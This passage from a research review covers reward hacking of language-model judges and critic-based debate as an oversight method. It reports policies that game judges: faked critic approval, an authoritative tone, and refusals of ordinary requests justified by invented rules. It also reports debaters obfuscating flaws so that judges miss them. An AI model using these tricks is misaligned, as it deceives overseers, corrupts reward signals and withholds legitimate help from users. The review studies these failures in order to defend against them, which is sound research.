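None of this explains why only one of Su's 12 runs with GPT-4o as the judge hacked the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies when policies find a bias by planting biases in the reward. In its environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a warm closing wish, a three-part format or praise for itself. The team recorded the two scores separately so they could date the start of hacking. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds,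 they found the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed their thresholds, and they took the most common result as the start.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical questions, with one bias per run. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

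| Planted bias | Task | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm tone | Instructions | No hacking | |
| Three-part format | Medical | No hacking | |

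The policy tended to start exploiting features earlier when they were associated with good answers. The team suggests that as training makes good answers more common, it also makes these features more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. This is plausible, but there were only six runs, and the two in which hacking started latest both involved self-praise, which could have been slow to develop for another reason. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but did not change the broad pattern.

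Exploits also differed in how fast they spread once they started. Most features became at least 40 points more common within 100 steps, but the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Even when asked directly for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The two runs without hacking may be the most informative. A warm tone earned the same bonus on medical questions and instruction-following, but the policy exploited it only on medical questions, by step 68. The team suspects that a warm tone was too rare on instruction-following, much like the lone "{" that Lyu and colleagues' policy hardly ever produced.

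Hacking also reduced the policy's real ability. Training with the normal judge alone raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. CHERRL can show when the policy starts exploiting the planted bias, but the normal judge is also a language model with biases, so CHERRL could miss hacking of that judge's score, which it treats as clean.

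### Judges that reason before deciding

Having a judge reason in writing before it gives a score can also strengthen it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Plain judges learned to give a score from 0 to 9 directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard model's written reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

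Every policy trained against a plain judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the highest possible reward while their gold-standard scores fell. With larger plain judges, up to 14 billion parameters, gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters seemed to do much better. Their gold-standard scores kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

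A Llama-3.1-8B policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about good habits. It claimed that a usage policy forbade the request, added text that looked like the end of the answer, praised its own refusal and made up a rule to justify it. The team found this strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. The gold-standard model also wrongly favored these refusals, even after the team rewrote its prompt to warn of the pattern.

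The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a baseline model about 90% of the time. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%, but another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86% by similar means. It invented extra requirements for the task, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

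Reasoning judges therefore changed the kind of hacking. The exploits that worked on plain judges failed on the gold-standard model, but the exploit found with a reasoning judge also worked on much larger models. This may be worse in practice, because people often check for hacking with a second, stronger judge, which would have missed it here.

The reasoning judges may have inherited the gold-standard model's weaknesses when they learned to imitate its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the imitation stage, and policies hacked those judges in the ordinary way, scoring poorly with the gold-standard model. For the four-billion-parameter judge, skipping imitation lowered agreement with the gold standard only from 85.9 to 85.1, so agreement on a fixed set of answers was almost no help in predicting how differently policies would hack the judge. But inheritance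 can't fully explain why the trick worked on GPT-4.1, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to many language models.

### Errors that several judges accept

Other exploits are much harder to see. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied convincing but wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B answered each problem several times and then judged its own answers without a reference answer. Training made it favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou compared the final answers with a hidden key, which the paper calls a hidden anchor. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy was still about 0.20.

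On average, the wrong answers became shorter and no more elaborate, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. In a control run that used the hidden key as the reward, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so rewarding the judge's verdicts probably caused it to widen in the main run.

Accuracy was low because Zhou had made the policy answer in a short, fixed format with its reasoning switched off. This matters for how widely the result applies. Let $a$ be accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects. Then

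$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)f-am$$

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed $1-a$. This follows from the definitions, so experiments can't really confirm it, but it suggests that the danger is greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong. When the policy could reason before it answered, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, which left few wrong answers that could convince the judge, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

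Next, Zhou gave the answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous vote of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. On average across the three, the unanimous vote accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

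Even in the mildest run, the vote was barely stricter than Llama alone, which accepted 57% of wrong answers. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The actual figures were 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore accounted for much of the vote's failure at first. By the end, the larger problem was that each judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers on its own, although the policy had trained against only one of them.

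Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If three judges each accept one wrong answer in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only one wrong answer in a thousand. If they all accept the same wrong answers, even a unanimous vote lets through one in ten. Zhou argues that judges without a reference answer all respond to roughly the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. As an answer becomes more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept it, so it also becomes more likely to pass any ordinary vote, whether the rule is majority or unanimity.

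Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that differences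 in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Kohli's judges assessed fixed text. Shared errors do more harm in training, where they lead to displacement again, because a vote lowers the pass rate of answers that fool one judge but barely changes the pass rate of answers that fool all of them. When Zhou used the unanimous vote as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge that Zhou had kept out of the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

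Voting can help. In a test on programming problems with no training against the judges, a unanimous vote of three judges rejected about five out of six wrong programs. That was better than any of the three did alone, though much worse than independent judges would have done. Hacking also doesn't occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the policy hacked the judge in three of five runs.

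### Whether a better judge is enough

A stronger judge usually extends the period of useful training and often leads to a better final policy, which is a good reason to pay for one. But by the selection formula, strong optimisation will still produce an exploit if it can reach even one weakness that scores higher than honest work. The judges in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best current models would probably be harder to fool, but nothing here suggests they would be impossible to fool.

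It is also hard to tell in advance which judge is better. In Liu and colleagues' study, a plain 14-billion-parameter judge given rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but policies still hacked it in the ordinary way. Tests on a small sample can mislead even before training begins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose prompt was tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 sets of examples. On the full collection of 54, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

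Seeing no hacking after changing the judge is also weak evidence that the change worked. Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no hacking in many later runs. But hacking had occurred in only one of the 12 earlier runs. At that rate, it would take about 35 consecutive runs without hacking to be 95% confident that the new prompt had made a difference.

The strongest evidence for better judging comes from changing the procedure but not the model. The Qwen3-4B judge in Zhou's experiment could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it could have caught most of the errors. Telling it to recompute the answer while looking at the policy's solution didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's solution. Zhou also trained the policy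 on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. That judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in later checks, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve much.

Having the judge write its own solution first requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that is easy to compare, which rules out essays and most research. In the programming test, Zhou picked the judge's favourite of 16 programs for each problem. With a judge of eight billion parameters, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one was 38 points, and making the judge write its own solution first cut it to 23. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the same step widened the gap from 59 points to 64.

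A judge that is weaker than the policy will often reject right answers to problems it can't solve itself. If it can solve only 40% of the problems and accepts only answers that match its own, it will reject nearly every right answer to the other 60%. On those problems, the policy would get more reward by predicting the judge's mistakes than by answering correctly.

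## Why a critic could help a weak judge

A critic can give a weak judge an easier task than solving the problem itself. If the critic points out a specific mistake, the judge only has to check that one point, which may be within its ability even when the whole problem isn't. For this to work, four things must be true:

1. The critic can find the flaw in a wrong answer.
2. The judge can recognise a real flaw once the critic has pointed it out.
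3. The judge can dismiss a false accusation against a right answer.
4. The critic earns more by looking for flaws than by agreeing.

If the critic can't find flaws, or the judge can't recognise them, wrong answers keep passing and the critic only uses extra compute. If the judge accepts false criticisms, right answers start to fail and the policy gets less reward for giving them. A critic that isn't rewarded for finding flaws will approve most answers, and the judge may treat that approval as further evidence that they are right.

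A critic can help a weak judge without being very good. In the earlier worked example, the judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 85% of confident shortcuts, so strong optimisation favoured the shortcuts. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in half of the shortcuts, and the judge recognises half of the flaws it is shown. The shortcuts' pass rate drops by a quarter, to 64%. If the judge also upholds one in twenty false accusations against correct answers, their pass rate drops to 76%, still well ahead of the shortcuts. If it upholds one in four, their pass rate drops to 60%, and the shortcuts are ahead again.

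### One missing order

The problem about the secretary's letters shows how little the judge may have to do. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, so the boss must already have delivered letters 1 to 7. Suppose $k$ of those seven are still in the pile at lunch. There are $\binom{7}{k}$ ways to choose them, and the secretary must type them from the highest number to the lowest, because later letters lie on top. Letter 9 then adds $k+2$ possibilities. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or may type it afterwards in any of $k+1$ places: before the others, between two of them, or last. The number of orders is

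$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=7\times2^6+2\times2^7=448+256=704$$

The policy's answer, 128, counts only the orders that start with letter 9. A critic could refute it with one counterexample, letter 7 then letter 9. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch and leaves letter 7 in the pile, then types letter 7 after lunch and letter 9 when the boss brings it. The problem allows this. All of the policy's 128 orders are possible and this one isn't among them, so the true number must be higher. The judge can check this argument without knowing how to reach 704.

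No critic took part in that run, although the policy's answer included invented lines in which a critic named Bob found no flaws. The judge nearly found the counterexample by itself. Its summary of the policy's argument has the secretary type letter 9 last, the opposite of what the policy wrote, but the judge didn't detect the difference. It could evidently produce such an order and only had to be prompted to compare it with the policy's list.

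This problem suits a critic unusually well because the missing order proves that the final answer is wrong. Often a critic can show only that the reasoning has a gap, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. The DeepMind judge had to rule on the final answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing a flaw, it might therefore have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than checking one step.

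The same problem also shows how a false accusation could work. If the policy had answered 704, a critic could have objected that letter 9 always lies on top of the pile, so the secretary must type it first. To reject this objection, the judge would have to notice that letter 9 may not have arrived yet. It missed this when the policy made the mistake, so it might also miss it when a critic did.

### Whether the critic knows more than the judge

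Before 2025, most debate evaluations tested untrained models or people, often with a source text hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A stronger model proposed and critiqued the answers, and a weaker model from the same developer judged them. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

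The main comparison was with one-sided argument (consultancy), in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic replies. The team measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's labels for that class that are correct with the share of the class that the judge identifies. If 60.8% of answers were right, a judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

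The table includes three mathematics pairings that the same team added in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). "Answer only" is closest to judge-only training, and "one critique" leaves out all later rebuttals.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | One-sided argument | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
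| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
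| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On puzzles, debate beat one-sided argument by 14.0 points with the Gemini models and 15.7 with the Claude models. On code, it gained 14.0 points with the larger Qwen pair, but only 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt. The changes in the other two code pairings, +1.4 and −0.2 points, showed no clear effect. Including mathematics, Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of eight pairings.

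For judge-only training, the more relevant baseline is a judge that reads only the answer, and debate still beats it in four of the five cases where it had seemed to help. The exception is mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 after reading only the answer. Debate looked helpful there because one-sided argument had made the judge worse. Among the other four, the gains are large on puzzles and code.

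A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it is higher for judges that accept and reject in more even proportions. The team then calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so more even proportions alone don't raise it. Debate's gains over one-sided argument were still 13 to 14 points on puzzles, 14 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, and about 6 points for the two successful mathematics pairings.

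Success in the original five pairings depended on how much better the critic was at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge reading the answer alone. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so those judges had almost nothing to gain from it. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

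The judge's ability to solve the problems mattered less than one might expect. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, but its macro-F1 reached 0.906 with a critic. Because it solved so few, making it write its own solution first, which worked well in Zhou's experiment, would probably have failed here. A critic could point to an example grid that broke the proposer's rule, and the judge could check the rule against that grid. Across the three successful pairings, debate reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged.

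Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in those three pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of answers. This result applies only to models that were not trained to debate. Rebuttals might matter more once a critic has learned to mislead, because the proposer could then expose a false accusation.

The evidence that a critic needs to classify answers better than the judge is suggestive but rests on five pairings. The two unsuccessful judges also behaved differently from the others. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own checking. With a critic, the successful judges did so at least 90% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Because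 the critic's small advantage and the judge's lack of checking occurred together, we can't tell from these pairings which caused the failures.

### Whether the judge can use what the critic knows

Kenton and colleagues separated a critic's knowledge from its ability to persuade. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers in its reward. In one version, the critic earned reward for labelling each answer correctly. It learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems, so the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other version, the critic earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict. It improved at this too, but slowly.

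This suggests that the judge can be the bottleneck even when the critic has the correct answer. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. The task was also harder than labelling, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as refute wrong ones. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the team didn't study the transcripts in detail, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

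Another possible reason is that knowing an answer is wrong differs from knowing where it goes wrong. A critic can correctly label the proposer's answer as wrong by solving the problem itself and getting a different number. But to persuade a judge that can't solve the problem, the critic must also find a mistake the judge can check.

A transcript from DeepMind's main debate experiment shows a critic doing this. The problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The policy worked out that a certain sum had to be at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that value. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no three positive numbers could produce it. The judge found that the three numbers would all have to be equal, which would make the sum 3, so it rejected the answer without finding the correct minimum itself.

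In another transcript, the policy correctly answered a problem about geometric sequences, but the critic accused it of misusing the condition for a sequence to be geometric. The judge recalculated the terms, confirmed that they met the condition and dismissed the objection. These transcripts show that a weaker judge can recognise a real flaw and reject a false one, but the team chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge succeeds.

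Results from other judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help them. Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

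These results show that a model judge may not benefit from a debate even when a strong debater argues for the truth. They don't show that people are better judges than models, because the study was designed so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. That left the human judges plenty of room to improve, whereas these two models already knew most of the answers. When copies of one model discussed a question as a panel, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

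Weaker judges may also find an argument between opponents hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two models work through their disagreements. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative format than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Its explanation is that a weak judge can verify an agreement reached step by step more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments. That is plausible, but models are unlikely to cooperate for long if training rewards each for the other's loss.

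### What the critic's reward encourages

Kenton and colleagues reward their critic whenever the judge rejects the answer, which gives it a strong incentive to look for flaws. Early in training the critic often conceded that the answer was right, but late in training it rarely did. The reward overrode the default prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions.

The same reward is as high for a false accusation that convinces the judge as for identifying a real flaw. It also makes the critic's opinion less informative. Disagreement from a critic that is free to agree is useful to the judge in itself, but if the critic attacks every answer, the judge can learn only from the content of its criticism.

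Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree and had no reward to maximise, which limits what their results can show about training. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also argued that the setup was closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. The team accepts that it wasn't adversarial and wants to train critics under both cooperative and competitive rewards.

The difference matters because their judges often followed the critic even when the critic was wrong. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge labelled 87.5% of cases correctly (its recall) when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems. But the team thinks the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to solve the problem for itself. This seems to conflict with the paper's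 finding that the same judge nearly always checked, but the paper counted checking only among correct verdicts, so it would have missed cases where the judge followed a mistaken critic.

A judge gives better verdicts when it defers to a critic that is honest and usually right. But if the critic is rewarded for every rejection, it can exploit that deference to get correct answers rejected, and some critics have learned to do this in training. In DeepMind's main comparison, the judge was still more accurate when training included a critic than when it used the judge alone, but the team had to limit the length of critiques.

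### Flaws that are too costly to find

Even an honest and capable critic may be unable to find a flaw it knows is there. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computation.

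Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one range does, but it would have to factor the number to say which. If it picks a range anyway, the proposer divides that range again and repeats the claim. The debate ends with a small range that almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge finds nothing wrong.

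An honest proposer can end up in nearly the same position if it gives a long, correct proof and a dishonest critic insists that there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, and so is nearly every step it checks in a dishonest one. If a dishonest argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, checking ten steps at random will miss it 99% of the time.

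Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is unusually hard. They were more concerned by debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a claim that sounded relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater would have either reached a true statement that was easy to defend or collected several false ones that made the wrong answer easy to support. The debater didn't need to know which claims were false, so questioning them wouldn't have revealed the false claims.

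The problem is probably mild in experiments with solutions about a page long, where a critic can check every line. It is likely to be worse for a research project or a large program. Training could also favour obfuscation without any intent to deceive. If critics regularly catch short wrong arguments but miss sprawling ones, the sprawling ones will pass more often and become more common, which would be another case of displacement.

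### Making the critic estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error, and gains more the larger the error.

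Suppose a prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average, it gains nothing from hiding the flaw. The estimator can also report that exactly one of the ten claims is false, which lets it give the original claim a low probability.

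The paper proves that an estimator can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from profiting, even when nobody can find the flaw. Its other main result is a proof that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all of its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on each smaller claim gives the conclusion an error rate of at most $\rho\epsilon$. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

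Arguments that draw on many independent pieces of evidence tend to be more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to discredit the whole proof. When the prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects its claim even if the claim is true. Rejecting some true claims to avoid accepting false ones is sensible for safety but a serious limitation in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof.

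The proofs also leave practical problems. The estimator's computation is modest relative to the prover's only if each claim splits into a few smaller ones, because the bound contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims. That factor is about a billion when $q$ is 10, although a trained model might need far less computation. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. With a $\rho$ of 4 and a depth of 5, that is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can change the score by as much as 1. Such a small reward for honesty could be hard to detect during training among much larger random swings.

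*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train this kind of debate with language models, using small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) on reading-comprehension questions. Larger models checked the final claims and supplied the estimator's training labels. With the smallest Llama model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 0.6, and its probability estimates never reliably improved. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with that model and close to zero with the larger ones.

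Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not produce good behaviour under ordinary training. They don't claim that their results refute the theory, and the experiment is too limited to do so. With the smallest model, the prover barely changed, as its KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat. The schedule allowed only about 20 prover updates in 100 rounds. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original question, and the labels were noisy.

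The experiment also didn't test obfuscation directly, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting them. Guan and Hou recommend first making the labels reliable, then improving the prover's smaller claims and training the estimator separately. They would wait until joint training works before testing it on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

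## What happened when a critic was trained alongside the policy

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a direct test of whether training with a critic reduces reward hacking. Policies trained on the judge's verdicts alone peaked and then got worse, while their reward kept rising. Policies trained with a critic peaked about two points higher and stayed near that level. The result is encouraging, but there were only a few runs, and the policies trained with a critic learned more slowly by design, which could explain part of the difference.

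### One model in two roles

The questions came from a private collection of competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Half were for training and half for validation. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, already fine-tuned with supervised learning, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Earlier teams had trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers, where a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. In this experiment, the proposer had to work out its own answer.

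The proposer and critic shared one set of weights. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and those votes set the rewards, $r$ for the proposer and $1-r$ for the critic. In either role, the model could reason privately before it wrote, and the judge and the other player saw only the visible text. The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, because critics had fooled the judge when they could write at length.

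For each question, the training program picked either the answer or the critique at random, and only that turn affected the weights. If it picked the answer, the policy wrote several answers, and each received one critique and a verdict. If it picked the critique, the policy wrote several critiques of a single answer, which made it easier to tell which critique had worked best.

As a result, only about half of each batch trained the proposer's answers, compared with the whole batch in judge-only training. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable.

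### Peak accuracy and lasting accuracy

The team compared both methods with RLVR, which served as a rough ceiling. All figures are for held-out problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| With a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Judge-only training peaked 4.67 points below RLVR, and adding a critic recovered 2.11 of those points:

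$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx45\%$$

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract. The figure compares peak accuracies and doesn't mean that the critic prevented 45% of the hacking.

After the peak, accuracy declined in judge-only training and judge MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and judge MCC held up for much longer.

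Kenton and colleagues consider this lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and they are right for tasks without known answers. In a judge-only run, reward keeps rising after accuracy peaks, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint by reward will pick a late one, well past the peak. With a critic, a late checkpoint was about as good as the best one. The practical benefit is therefore the difference in accuracy late in training, which was larger than 2.1 points.

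That benefit shrinks if experts can grade a sample of answers. With 400 graded answers at each checkpoint, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to reveal a large drop but not to locate the peak exactly. A developer could then stop a judge-only run near its peak, and the gain from adding a critic would be close to the 2.1-point difference in peaks. Grading a sample is much less practical when each answer takes an expert several days to check.

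The team also relied on known answers when it designed the debate. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit on the critic's visible text. Without known answers, they couldn't have seen that collapse, although a critic that won almost every debate would have been a warning sign.

It is less clear why the peak was higher. The paper suggests that a more reliable judge lets the policy keep learning mathematics longer before it turns to persuasion. It doesn't explain why accuracy then levelled off below RLVR. The two roles may have interfered with each other, since they shared weights. Separate weights would avoid this but would double the memory needed. Training with a critic also took more steps to reach its peak, so the extra accuracy required more computation.

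### How the proposer's exploits changed

In judge-only training, the proposer learned to write text that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text, and by 60% almost all did. The proposer also adopted a very authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge often gave high rewards to wrong answers with these features. But correct answers can also contain such impersonation, so the 90% figure isn't an error rate.

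The proposer's prompt may have led to this exploit. The proposer was told that an opponent called Bob would look for errors, and that the judge might be less capable and would rely on the proposer's explanation. Nobody played Bob in judge-only training, so the proposer could invent his approval, as it did in the letters problem. Its answer there repeats the prompt's phrase "exceptionally legible", which suggests the wording influenced what it wrote. A different prompt might have led to a different exploit.

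The judge's prompt included a statement that Bob wasn't in the transcript and an instruction to ignore persuasive language, but the impersonation spread anyway. The judge also checked less as training went on, and its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the change must have come from the answers it was reading. This is more serious than a fixed preference for certain words, because the proposer had learned to make the judge less careful.

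When trained with a critic, the proposer didn't show the same behaviour late in training. It still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the team saw no impersonation. The judge also kept working through the answer and the critique step by step.

A critic could make impersonation less rewarding by pointing out the invented lines and by making criticisms that contradict a claim that Bob found no errors. A shortcut is harder to attack because the critic must show that the missing step matters. In the selection formula, a critic would lower the pass rate of impersonation more than that of shortcuts, so shortcuts would survive.

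This explanation fits the observations, but the paper doesn't test it. The paper also gives no figures for how common shortcuts were in either kind of training, so they may have become more common once impersonation stopped working, which would be displacement, or they may have been just as common all along. Kenton and colleagues only partly automated their analysis of the transcripts, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand which exploits the critic prevents. It would help to add impersonating lines to a fixed set of wrong answers, then measure how many more the judge accepts with and without a critique.

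### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues expected a critic to matter more when the judge couldn't solve the problems itself. They tested this with the weakened judge described earlier, which had no chain of thought and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. They compared training with the judge alone, with one critique, and with a critique that the proposer could rebut.

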